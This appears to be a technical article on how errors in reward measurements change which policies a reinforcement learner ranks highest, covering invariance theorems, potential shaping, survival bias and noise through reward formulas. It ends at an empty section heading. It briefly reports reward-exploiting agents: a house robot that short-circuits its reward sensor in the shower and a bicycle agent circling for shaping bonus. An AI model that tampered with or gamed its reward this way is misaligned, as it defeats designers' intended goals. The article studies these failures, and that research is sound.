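# How Errors in Reward Measurements Change Which Policies a Reinforcement Learner Ranks Highest

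## The reward channel and the ranking of policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward very often comes from measurements of the world, such as a camera's estimate of where a body is, a detector's check of whether a task succeeded, or a mark from a person who watched part of what happened. These measurements contain errors. Some errors change the size of the reward but leave the same behaviour scoring best. Others make a different behaviour score best, and training then steers the program toward that behaviour instead.

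For example, a designer may train a simulated two-legged walker to move like an expert by rewarding it at every moment for how closely the positions of its feet, knees and torso match the expert's. A camera measures the walker's positions, but it occasionally loses sight of a foot when one leg passes behind the other. The reward program must still output a number for that moment. It may skip the missing foot, guess its position or enter a zero, and training treats the resulting reward as a measure of how well the walker moved.

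Robotics researchers routinely use rewards of this type. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) reconstructs a person's movements from a video, transfers them to a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and trains a controller with a reward for tracking the reconstructed motion. The camera supplies the motion to be copied, not the robot's own position, but the reward depends on the difference between the two, so an error in either affects the reward.

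### States, actions, policies and returns

The agent is the program that acts. Santana (2025) describes the standard cycle in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the situation with enough information to choose an action, and picks one. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. For the walker, the state might hold the angles and speeds of its joints, and an action might set the force at each joint. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It usually gives the probability of taking action a in state s, written π(a | s).

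A single reward says little about a policy, because an action can pay now and cost later. The quantity that matters is the return, the sum of the rewards over one run, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ = 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Since both the world and the policy can involve chance, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Its expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities.

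A small example from Santana shows how policies acquire an order. An agent stands either on hard ground or on sand. Food lies on the sand, and the agent earns 1 for every step on which it chooses to stay there; everything else earns 0. From the hard ground, trying to move brings it to the sand with probability 0.8, and trying to stay lets it slip there with probability 0.1. Take γ = 0.9. An agent that stays on the sand for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Three policies, all starting from the hard ground, then compare as follows:

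- "Move to the sand, then stay" has an expected return V that satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.8.
- "Always stay" satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × V), so V is about 4.7.
- "Always move" never earns anything, so V is 0.

If the food paid 2 instead of 1, the figures would be 17.6, 9.5 and 0, in the same order.

An ideal learner responds only to the order in which a reward ranks policies by expected return. Its task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, and for this it only needs to know which of any two policies does better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes rewards that put all policies in the same order from rewards that merely share the same best policies. The first condition is stronger, because two rewards can share the same best policies and rank all the others differently.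 The full order matters in practice because a learner with limited time seldom reaches the best policy, and the order of the policies it does reach determines which changes count as improvements. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a known result that identifies exactly which changes to a reward preserve the order. The simplest is multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

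In practice, the policy a learner ends up with depends on more than the ranking of policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that adding suitable intermediate rewards can speed up learning, and so change which policy the agent has after a fixed amount of training, even though the ranking stays the same. The ranking determines which policies are best under a given reward, but not how quickly a particular algorithm finds one of them, or whether it does at all.

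### The policy's input and the reward channel

A bad measurement can enter training through the state or the reward. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty tasks for testing learners under disturbance, models these with separate functions. One function perturbs the state before the policy receives it, and so affects the next action. The other perturbs the reward before the agent uses it to update the policy, but the agent's success still depends on the unperturbed reward.

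An error in the policy's input harms the agent's behavior every time it acts, during and after training. An error in the reward does harm only through what the agent learns from it, because the policy doesn't need a reward to act once training is over.

The reward channel is everything between the true state of the world and the reward number the learner receives: the sensor, the software that interprets its readings, the reward formula, and the human or automatic judge if there is one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) replace the usual single reward with two. The true reward is the one the designer intends, and the observed reward is the channel's output. The gap between them may differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which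 raises the observed reward to its maximum while the true reward may be small.

An experimenter who wants to know what a faulty reward does has good reason to leave the policy's input alone, because noise in the input makes the task itself harder. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, explain why: once the observations are noisy, the latest one no longer tells the agent everything relevant about the state, and the agent has to estimate the rest. They trained agents on three simulated movement tasks, and mild observation noise already did heavy damage on the two harder ones, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. The losses can be enormous. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one algorithm learning to control Walker2d, a standard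 simulated two-legged walker, finished with a score of 4,244 on clean observations and 318 on heavily noised ones. (The heavy noise was both larger and more persistent from step to step, so the drop does not show which property did the harm.)

If noise corrupts both a walking agent's input and its reward, and the agent falls over, the experimenter can't tell whether it learned the wrong goal or learned the right goal but couldn't sense its own legs. If only the reward is corrupted, the agent still has all the information it needs to walk well. If it then walks worse than an agent trained on the true reward, over enough repeated trainings to rule out luck, the corrupted reward caused the difference. The experimenter scores both agents by the true reward, because the observed reward is the one being tested.

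This makes the setup somewhat less realistic. In Murphy's general picture, an agent computes the reward itself by comparing its internal estimate of the situation with its goal. A bad camera would then corrupt both the input and the reward, so when the walker lost track of its foot, its reward would be wrong too.

### Kinds of corruption

Body-tracking software reports keypoints, the estimated positions of body parts such as a foot or a knee. Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, classified the errors of the two leading programs of the time and found that about 75% of keypoints fell within the margin on which human annotators agree. Small deviations from the correct position were the most frequent error but lowered the accuracy score only a little. Keypoints placed far from any body part lowered it the most. Legs were especially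 difficult, because people's legs often hide each other and the left looks much like the right.

Accuracy has improved since 2017, but the reported causes of error are much the same. *Ampe-DB* (2026), a video dataset of a Ghanaian game that depends on the players' leg movements, lists overlapping limbs, motion blur, missed detections and left-right confusion as likely sources of error in its keypoints. *Recovering Biomechanical Signals from Missing Keypoints Using Temporal Interpolation* (2026) used a single walking sequence, in which the detection rate was only 81.2% before the experimenters removed any data.

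Other reward channels end in a verdict instead of a position. For an agent that operates a computer, an automatic evaluator may decide whether the agent completed its task, and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats that verdict as a noisy stand-in for the true reward. Across both sorts of channel, six kinds of corruption cover most of what goes wrong:

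- Random jitter: each reading lands a little off the true value, with no preferred direction.
- Constant bias: every reading is off by the same amount in the same direction, as when a badly aligned camera places both feet too high.
- Missing readings: the sensor returns nothing, and the reward program has to leave the keypoint out, reuse an old value or insert a placeholder such as zero.
- Delay: the reading describes an earlier moment than the one the program is scoring.
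- False positives: the judge rewards a failure.
- False negatives: the judge withholds reward from a success.

These kinds of error can overlap. When a person leaves the picture, the camera-only tracker in *Robust Real-Time Monocular Human Pose Estimation with Insole-Based Sensor Fusion* (2026) keeps outputting the last visible posture. The current reading is missing, but the reward program would receive an out-of-date position that looks like an ordinary one.

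### Rescaling and reordering

Suppose the walker can adopt one of three policies: a long stride close to the expert's, a cautious shuffle, or a stumble. The table gives invented expected returns for each policy under the true reward and under two faulty reward channels.

| Policy | True return | Observed return, channel A | Observed return, channel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 10 | 5 | 5 |
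| Shuffle | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Stumble | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Channel A halves every policy's observed return. This rescaling leaves the long stride ahead of the shuffle and the shuffle ahead of the stumble, so a learner that maximises the observed return still ends up with the long stride. Channel B produces a reordering, a change that makes at least two policies swap places, and the shuffle now scores best. This might happen because the long stride and the stumble often carry one foot behind the other leg, where the camera loses it and the reward drops, while the shuffle keeps both feet in view. The learner then adopts the shuffle and loses 2 units of true return. This loss is the regret, the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the learned one.

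Channel B is more accurate by the usual measure, average error. Its three returns differ from the true ones by 5, 1 and 1.5, an average of 2.5, against 3.5 for channel A. Anyone who chose between the channels on this basis would pick the one that trains the wrong gait. Errors do harm when they affect some behaviours more than others, and their overall size is a poor guide to that difference.

Researchers disagree about how often real errors behave like channel B. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that for REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them, independent reward noise that averages out to zero leaves the estimated direction of improvement correct on average. The learner may need more runs to reach the same result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) considers a judge with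 fixed rates of false positives and false negatives. It finds that the average observed reward is a linear function of the true one, so successes still get higher rewards than failures on average as long as the two rates add up to less than one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), however, lets the error rates vary with the question and concludes that noise weakens the learning signal and makes training settle at a worse point. Everitt and colleagues object to the assumption that errors average out, since nothing guarantees that a reward channel is right on average. The broken shower sensor, for example, gives the maximum reward every time.

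A second dispute concerns how to test a reward before training on it. An obvious candidate is rank correlation, which measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items. Spearman's rho, a common version, is 0.5 between the true returns and channel B. A third channel that kept the long stride on top but swapped the shuffle with the stumble would also have a rho of 0.5, yet a learner that found its top policy would lose no true return. Another question is whether to rank whole policies or single moments. Comparing policies means running a great many of them. Comparing the true and observed rewards of single moments avoids this, but a channel that orders moments well may still order policies badly if its few mistakes all fall on the same gait.

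## Which changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies intact

Rescaling isn't the only harmless change to a reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly which changes keep every policy in its place. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It holds fixed the discount factor γ and the dynamics, meaning the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ then rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of the following changes turns R₁ into R₂:

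- Positive scaling: R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′), for some constant c > 0.
- Potential shaping: R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number.
- Successor-state redistribution: any change that keeps the average reward of each action in each state, so that Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′), with both sums running over the possible next states s′.

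Skalse and Abate were studying how to infer a person's goals from behaviour, but the theorem applies to any two rewards, including a true reward and an observed one. If a reward channel's errors combine only these changes, an ideal learner reaches the same policy as it would with the true reward. Any other error reverses the order of at least one pair of policies, or ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

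Redistribution is the least familiar of the three. In Santana's example of the hard ground and the sand, trying to move off the hard ground succeeds with probability 0.8. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure therefore averages 0.8 per attempt, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 4 for failure. The two rank policies the same way, even though the second rewards failure, because the agent controls only whether it tries and the average reward for trying is the same.

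This equivalence depends on the dynamics. If attempts succeeded with probability 0.9, the sensible reward would average 0.9 and the absurd one 0.4. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove that a reward produced by redistribution in one environment can have any average in another, for actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. A redistribution that preserves the ranking of policies in a simulator may therefore change it on a real robot.

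### How potential shaping cancels out

Potential shaping can change the reward of every single step, but almost all of the changes cancel over a run. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the result after T steps:

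γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. Jenner and colleagues compare this to a physical force such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two places depends on the end points and not on the route.

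Designers use shaping to speed up learning by adding small rewards for progress towards a distant goal. Klassen (2016) describes a well-known failure of shaping in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for heading towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, because it received the extra reward each time it approached the goal and no penalty for riding away.

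A bonus that came from a potential, such as the negative of the distance to the goal, would have subtracted as much reward for riding away as it added for riding back. A full circle would earn no net bonus, apart from small effects of discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace several such "bugs" to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

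The cancellation also requires the shaping to use the learner's discount factor. Suppose the designer shapes with γ₁, the learner discounts with γ₂, and the potential is X in one state and zero everywhere else. Entering that state adds γ₁X to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts X, which the learner discounts to γ₂X, so each visit adds a net (γ₁ − γ₂)X. With X = 10, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.1 per visit and can gain more by returning. Skalse and Abate use this net gain to prove that a mismatch in the discount factor can change which policy is best, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes.

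### Why no other change works

The proof that the list is complete starts by rewriting the expected return. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted, and let r(s, a) be the average reward for doing so. The policy's expected return J is then

J = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. This explains at once why redistribution is harmless, since it doesn't change r at all.

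It also means that a policy affects its return only through its visit counts d, and that the return is linear in them. These counts place each policy at a point in a space with one axis per state-action pair. Policies with equal returns lie on a hyperplane, and the reward determines which way it faces. If the hyperplanes of two rewards faced different ways, some small change in the visit counts would raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other.

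The hard part of the proof is showing that enough policies exist to make such a shift possible. Skalse and Abate prove that if a policy takes every action with nonzero probability, any small enough shift in its visit counts that the dynamics permit gives the visit counts of another policy. Two rewards that rank all policies alike must therefore have sheets that face the same way, and their returns must satisfy J₂ = a·J₁ + b with a > 0.

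Scaling accounts for a, and potential shaping accounts for the rest. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| average rewards, but the visit counts can vary in only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent directions because the dynamics constrain them. The difference, |S|, is the number of independent ways to change the average rewards that add the same constant to every policy's return. Potential shaping has one free number per state, so it covers all of them.

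Few changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies intact. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,000 average rewards, one for each pair of state and action. Scaling and shaping cover only 101 of the 1,000 independent directions in which these averages could change. An error with no particular structure would almost never fall entirely within those 101 directions, so nearly every real measurement error changes the ranking of some policies.

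An error that changes the ranking of policies may do little harm. The theorem determines only whether the ranking changes, so it treats an error that swaps two policies whose returns differ by a millionth the same as one that puts the worst policy first. Skalse and Abate list this among the limits of their analysis. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they instead use a distance between rewards that is built on the theorem. The plain numerical difference would not work, because for any reward R that doesn't rate all policies equally, 0.001·R and −0.001·R are almost the same numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

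Potential shaping, scaling and redistribution also leave the ranking of policies intact for a walker, whose joint angles vary continuously. The cancellation in potential shaping doesn't depend on the number of states. Only the claim that no other changes preserve the ranking requires finitely many states.

### Keeping only the best policy

A designer who only needs the best policy to stay best can tolerate many more changes to the reward, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out exactly which ones. A new reward R₂ has the same best policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number such that, for every state s and action a,

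Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that are best under R₁. Ψ(s) acts as the value of a state under the new reward, the most that an agent starting there can expect to collect. The best actions have to reach this value and all others have to fall short of it, but it makes no difference by how much. A reward channel could misjudge every bad action wildly, and even put the bad actions in the wrong order among themselves, without changing what an ideal learner finally does.

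The inequality above is compatible with an older result that seems to contradict it. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping preserves the best policy, and that any transformation other than shaping and positive linear changes may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. They wanted a bonus that a designer could safely add without knowing the dynamics. The inequality assumes the dynamics and the original reward are known, which permits many changes that would be unsafe in other settings.

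Partial knowledge of the dynamics may not add much to the set of safe bonuses. Jenner and colleagues considered a designer who knows only that certain transitions are impossible. For this designer, potential shaping is still the only bonus that is safe to add to every reward, provided that whenever a state could lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that could lead to them.

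When a reward is measured with errors, the environment is the one the agent trains in, so the results for fixed dynamics are relevant. Nobody designs measurement errors, such as a camera's, to satisfy the inequality in the weaker condition, so that condition mostly describes how an error can be harmless by luck.

### Constant offsets

In a task that never ends, a channel that adds the same constant c to the reward at every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This offset is potential shaping with the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ), in every state, because γΦ − Φ then equals c. It raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), which is 10 for c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

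The argument fails when a run can end early, for instance because the walker falls over. Theorists usually model the end of a run as a terminal state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues require the potential to be zero in such states, but the constant potential above is not zero. The offset then adds c to the reward for each step that the run lasts, so it favours policies that keep the run going longer.

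In a walking task with no discounting, policy A might walk well but fall after 100 steps, while policy B barely moves but stays up for 1,000.

| Policy | Steps before the end | Reward per step | Total | Total with 0.1 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 | 110 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 150 |

The offset is a tenth of what A earns per step, but it reverses the order. Any offset above about 0.056 would do the same. Negative offsets have the opposite effect. If the channel subtracts 1.1 from the reward at every step, A earns −0.1 per step and −10 in total, so a policy that falls over on its first step ranks higher, with a total of −0.1.

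The offset needed to reverse the ranking depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the returns of A and B are about 63.4 and 5.0. Adding 0.1 to the reward at each step raises them to 69.7 and 15.0, so A stays ahead. The offset would have to exceed about 1.6 for B to rank first, because most of B's extra steps come late and are heavily discounted. If every run lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does, the offset doesn't change the ranking.

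### Survival bias in imitation learning

Reward formulas can contain an offset like this unintentionally. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found one in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. These methods train a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability D(s, a) that action a in state s came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward when this probability is higher. A common reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is never negative, so continuing the task always yields at least as much reward as ending it.

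Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the run ends. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both runs, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looper's, which gives D = 2/3. The expert never moves back from 2 to 1, so that move has D = 0. With logarithms to base 10, the rewards are about 0.30 for the move from 1 to 2, 0.48 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. (Another base would only rescale them.) With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the agent does better by not behaving like the expert, even though the discriminator is optimal. The expert's route would win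 only if the reward for the move from 1 to 2 were less than 0.01.

They also trained an agent on Hopper, a standard simulated one-legged robot, with a reward that held no information about the expert. The reward was constant because it came from an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every action. The agent scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than one trained by behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's actions. A constant positive reward only encourages the agent to keep the episode going, and on Hopper that is already a good part of the task. A decent score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward measures anything.

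The same bias causes failure on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had people demonstrate two tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as reaching a block in as few frames as possible. With the positive reward and no special treatment of the end of a run, the agent failed completely to reproduce the expert's behaviour, even with 600 demonstrations.

Changing the formula to log D(s, a) only reverses the bias, because every step then has a negative reward and the agent maximizes its total reward by ending the run early. Another variant, log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)), can take either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most of the rewards are negative, and agents often learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

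Their remedy is to have the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the end, instead of assuming that reward is zero. An extra input marks this state for the discriminator, and the agent keeps collecting the learned reward forever. If the expert ends the run, the agent can then be rewarded for ending it too. The change also keeps constant offsets from altering the ranking of policies, because an offset c that continues after the end adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, as in an endless task.

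### Rankings of steps, trajectories and policies

A reward function can rank single steps by their immediate rewards, trajectories (complete records of one run) by their returns, and policies by their expected returns. A change to the reward may preserve one ranking and break another. The trajectory column in the table compares runs that begin in the same state.

| Change to the reward | Ranking of single steps | Ranking of trajectories | Ranking of policies |
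|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | kept | kept | kept |
| Potential shaping | can change | kept | kept |
| Successor-state redistribution | can change | can change | kept |
| Squaring positive rewards | kept | can change | can change |

A monotone change to the reward, one that never puts a smaller reward above a larger one, can still change the ranking of policies. A return is a sum, so it depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Squaring nonnegative rewards, for example, is monotone, but it stretches the gaps between large rewards more than the gaps between small ones. Suppose one policy always earns 0.5 and 0.5 over two undiscounted steps, and another always earns 0.9 and 0.05. The first has the higher return, 1.0 against 0.95. After squaring, the first has a return of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and the second has 0.81 + 0.0025, or about 0.81, so the second ranks higher.

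When outcomes involve chance, a reward error can also change the ranking of policies while preserving the ranking of trajectories. Suppose a careful gait always returns 5, while a fast gait returns 9 half of the time and 0 when the walker falls, for an average of 4.5. If a faulty channel records 12 instead of 9, the three possible trajectories keep their order, but the fast gait now averages 6 and ranks above the careful one. When neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, each policy produces a single trajectory from a given start, so an error that preserves the ranking of trajectories also preserves the ranking of policies.

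People who train a reward from human judgements face the same difficulty, because they often ask only which of two trajectories is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that when outcomes depend partly on chance, even perfect answers to every such question may not be enough to find the best policy. Comparisons between gambles over trajectories would be enough, because one can infer from them how much better one trajectory is than another.

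Comparisons that contain mistakes can also reveal how far apart two returns are, if the judge makes more mistakes the closer the returns are. With unlimited data, the size of the gap can be calculated from the rate of mistakes, but only if the mistakes follow a known formula. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on that assumption.

A changed reward can also rank single steps wrongly and still rank policies correctly. For example, a run of two steps might pay 0 and then 1, again without discounting. Shaping with a potential of 1 in the middle state and 0 at the start and the end changes these rewards to 1 and then 0. The rank correlation between the old and new rewards of the two steps is −1, but the ranking of policies stays the same. In the squaring example, the rank correlation between steps is 1, but the best policy changes.

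## How measurement errors pass through a reward formula

Skalse and Abate's theorem compares two fixed reward functions, but a noisy channel can give the same pose a reward of 0.8 at one moment and 0.6 at the next. The theorem still applies if we replace the noisy reward with its average over the noise.

### The average observed reward

Suppose that each time the agent takes action a in state s, the channel draws a fresh error from a distribution that depends only on s and a. Let r̄(s, a) be the average observed reward for that action in that state. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a policy's expected observed return is

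Ĵ = Σ d(s, a) · r̄(s, a),

where d(s, a) is again the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The spread of the errors doesn't appear in this formula. Two channels with the same averages rank all policies the same way, even if one is exact and the other is badly wrong at every step. Only the difference between r̄ and the true reward r can change what an ideal learner does.

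*On Training in Imagination* works out what this difference does to REINFORCE. Let B be the discounted sum of the differences r̄ − r that a policy collects on average over a run. If the learner estimates its direction of improvement from K runs, the mean squared error of that estimate is

(variance of the estimate from one run) / K + ‖∇B‖²,

where ∇B describes how B changes as the policy's parameters change. More runs shrink the first term and leave the second as it was. A channel that adds the same amount to every reward has ∇B = 0 if all runs last equally long, so a bias misleads the learner only to the extent that it varies with behaviour.

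Some algorithms estimate the value of each available action and then take the largest estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the result is too high on average because taking the maximum favors positive errors over negative ones. If all actions are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average excess is about 0.56σ for two actions and 1.54σ for ten. This excess can mislead a learner with little data even when r̄ = r, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies under r̄, and it shrinks as the estimates improve.

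### Noise before and after the formula

Noise can enter a measurement that the program feeds into the reward formula, or it can be added to the reward after the program has computed it. Noise added to the computed reward does not change how an ideal learner ranks policies if it averages to zero for every state and action.

That condition can fail even when the noise does not depend directly on the state. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models noise that depends on the size of the reward. It divides the range of rewards into intervals and gives each interval its own probabilities of being changed into another. Such noise can change which policy ranks highest. Suppose the true reward is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the channel reports a 1 as 0.5 half of the time. The average observed rewards are then 0, 0.5 and 0.75. A policy that earns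 1 on 55% of its steps and 0 on the rest has a true average of 0.55, which beats a policy that always earns 0.5. But its observed average is 0.41, so it ranks below the policy that always earns 0.5.

A designer who knows the probabilities can correct this. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) replaces each observed reward with a surrogate value, chosen so that the average surrogate equals the true reward. In the example, the designer would replace every observed 1 with 1.5 and leave the other values unchanged. A true reward of 1 then yields 1.5 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 1.

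Noise in a measurement behaves differently, because the reward formula transforms it. Let g be the formula and x the true value of the measured quantity, and suppose the sensor reports x + ε, where the error ε averages zero and has variance s². For small errors,

average of g(x + ε) ≈ g(x) + ½ · g″(x) · s²,

where g″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the formula curves. The slope of g drops out because errors upward and downward cancel. The curvature remains because on a curved line a step up and an equal step down change the result by different amounts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a two-point example with squaring. A quantity that is 0 or 2 with equal probability averages 1, and the square of that average is 1. The average of the squares is 2, and the gap of 1 is exactly the variance.

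A sensor can be right on average and equally precise everywhere but still produce a biased reward. A straight-line formula introduces no bias. A formula that curves by the same amount everywhere, as squaring does, shifts every reward by the same constant. With any other formula, the bias depends on the state.

In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used this expansion to choose between reward formulas. In one of their tasks, an agent moves a small window over an image to find a handwritten digit. Its reward depends on p, the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct digit, and p contains errors because the classifier is still learning. A common formula is log p, whose curvature gives a bias of about −s²/(2p²). If the standard deviation s is 0.05, the bias is −0.005 at p = 0.5 and −0.125 at p = 0.1. The bias therefore lowers the reward most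 when the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct digit. A reward that is linear in p has no such bias.

Li and colleagues measured the classifier's errors against the outputs of a fully trained one and found that they averaged close to zero for nearly all of training, as the argument requires. When they computed the reward from the fully trained classifier, the logarithmic and linear formulas performed about equally well. With the classifier that was still learning, the linear formula, cut off at zero, came much closer to that performance than the logarithmic one did. Its advantage was largest on a task with 128 classes, where p is often near zero. The experiments used only three random seeds each, and the linear formula also reduces the variance of the reward, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from removing the bias. The cut-off also brings back some curvature,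 because it raises negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The next four cases are derivations. Their numbers follow from a formula and stated assumptions, not from experiments.

### Jitter in a pose reward

Rewards for copying a movement usually fall off exponentially with the squared distance from the expert's pose, according to *Advancing Monocular Video-Based Gait Analysis Using Motion Imitation with Physics-Based Simulation* (Smyrnakis, Karakostas and Cotton, 2024). The simplest version is exp(−a·d²), which gives a reward of 1 to a pose that matches the expert's exactly. Here d² is the squared distance summed over all keypoint coordinates, and a sets how strict the reward is.

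Suppose each of D coordinates has an independent, normally distributed error with variance s². Averaging over the error in a single coordinate, whose true deviation from the expert is x, gives

(1 + 2as²)^(−1/2) · exp(−a·x² / (1 + 2as²)).

The full reward is a product of such terms, so its average is

(1 + 2as²)^(−D/2) · exp(−a·d² / (1 + 2as²)).

*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) contains a more general version of this formula. The integral is the same, but the uncertainty is about where a robot will be rather than where a camera sees it.

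A walker with seven keypoints in two dimensions has D = 14. If distances are in metres, a = 5 and the standard deviation s is 0.10, then 2as² = 0.1. The factor in front is 1.1⁻⁷, or 0.51, and the strictness falls from 5 to 4.55. Jitter of 10 cm in every coordinate thus roughly halves the reward and makes it slightly less strict, but doesn't change the order of the poses.

Jitter nearly rescales the reward, but it also makes the formula slightly less strict, which can reverse the ranking of policies that are almost tied. Suppose a steady policy earns a true reward of 0.5 on every step, and an erratic one alternates between 1 and 0.03, averaging 0.515. Under jitter, the steady policy's measured reward averages 0.273 and the erratic one's averages 0.267. A learner that switches to the steady policy loses about 3% of the true return.

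Halving the pose reward can matter more when the total reward includes another term that the jitter doesn't affect. If a more accurate gait raises the pose reward by 0.10 and an energy penalty by 0.07, its total true reward is 0.03 higher. Jitter shrinks the pose gain to about 0.05 but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the more accurate gait's total measured reward is about 0.02 lower.

The sign of the bias depends on the distance from the target. An exponential reward curves downward near its peak and upward in its tails, so noise lowers the average reward of a good pose and raises that of a very bad one. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* uses this effect so that its learner explores uncertain states when far from the target and favours predictable ones when near it. In a corrupted reward, the same effect would favour poses that the camera measures poorly,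 but only when they are far from the expert's. With 14 coordinates, jitter raises the average reward only where d² exceeds about 1.47. The true reward there is below 0.001, so jitter lowers the walker's reward wherever that reward is large enough to matter.

The argument so far assumes the same error variance in every pose, but the error variance of real pose estimators changes with the pose. *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP* (Fan, 2026), an unreviewed single-author study, tested four models and found lower accuracy on hidden keypoints than overall in every combination of model and dataset. The accuracy score exaggerates the gap because it counts people with no hidden keypoints as misses. Errors in elbow and knee angles, which this flaw doesn't affect, also grew when the joint was hidden.

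When the variance of the measurement error differs between poses, the otherwise harmless factor of 0.51 can change how the poses rank. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 when the walker's legs are in full view and 0.10 when they overlap. A perfect pose then earns an average reward of 0.84 in full view and 0.51 with overlapping legs. A pose in full view earns more on average than the perfect overlapping pose until its squared error reaches about 0.10, or an error of 12 cm at each of the seven keypoints. If the expert's legs cross at some point in every stride, the learner can gain reward by keeping its own legs apart.

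### The same jitter under a squared-error reward

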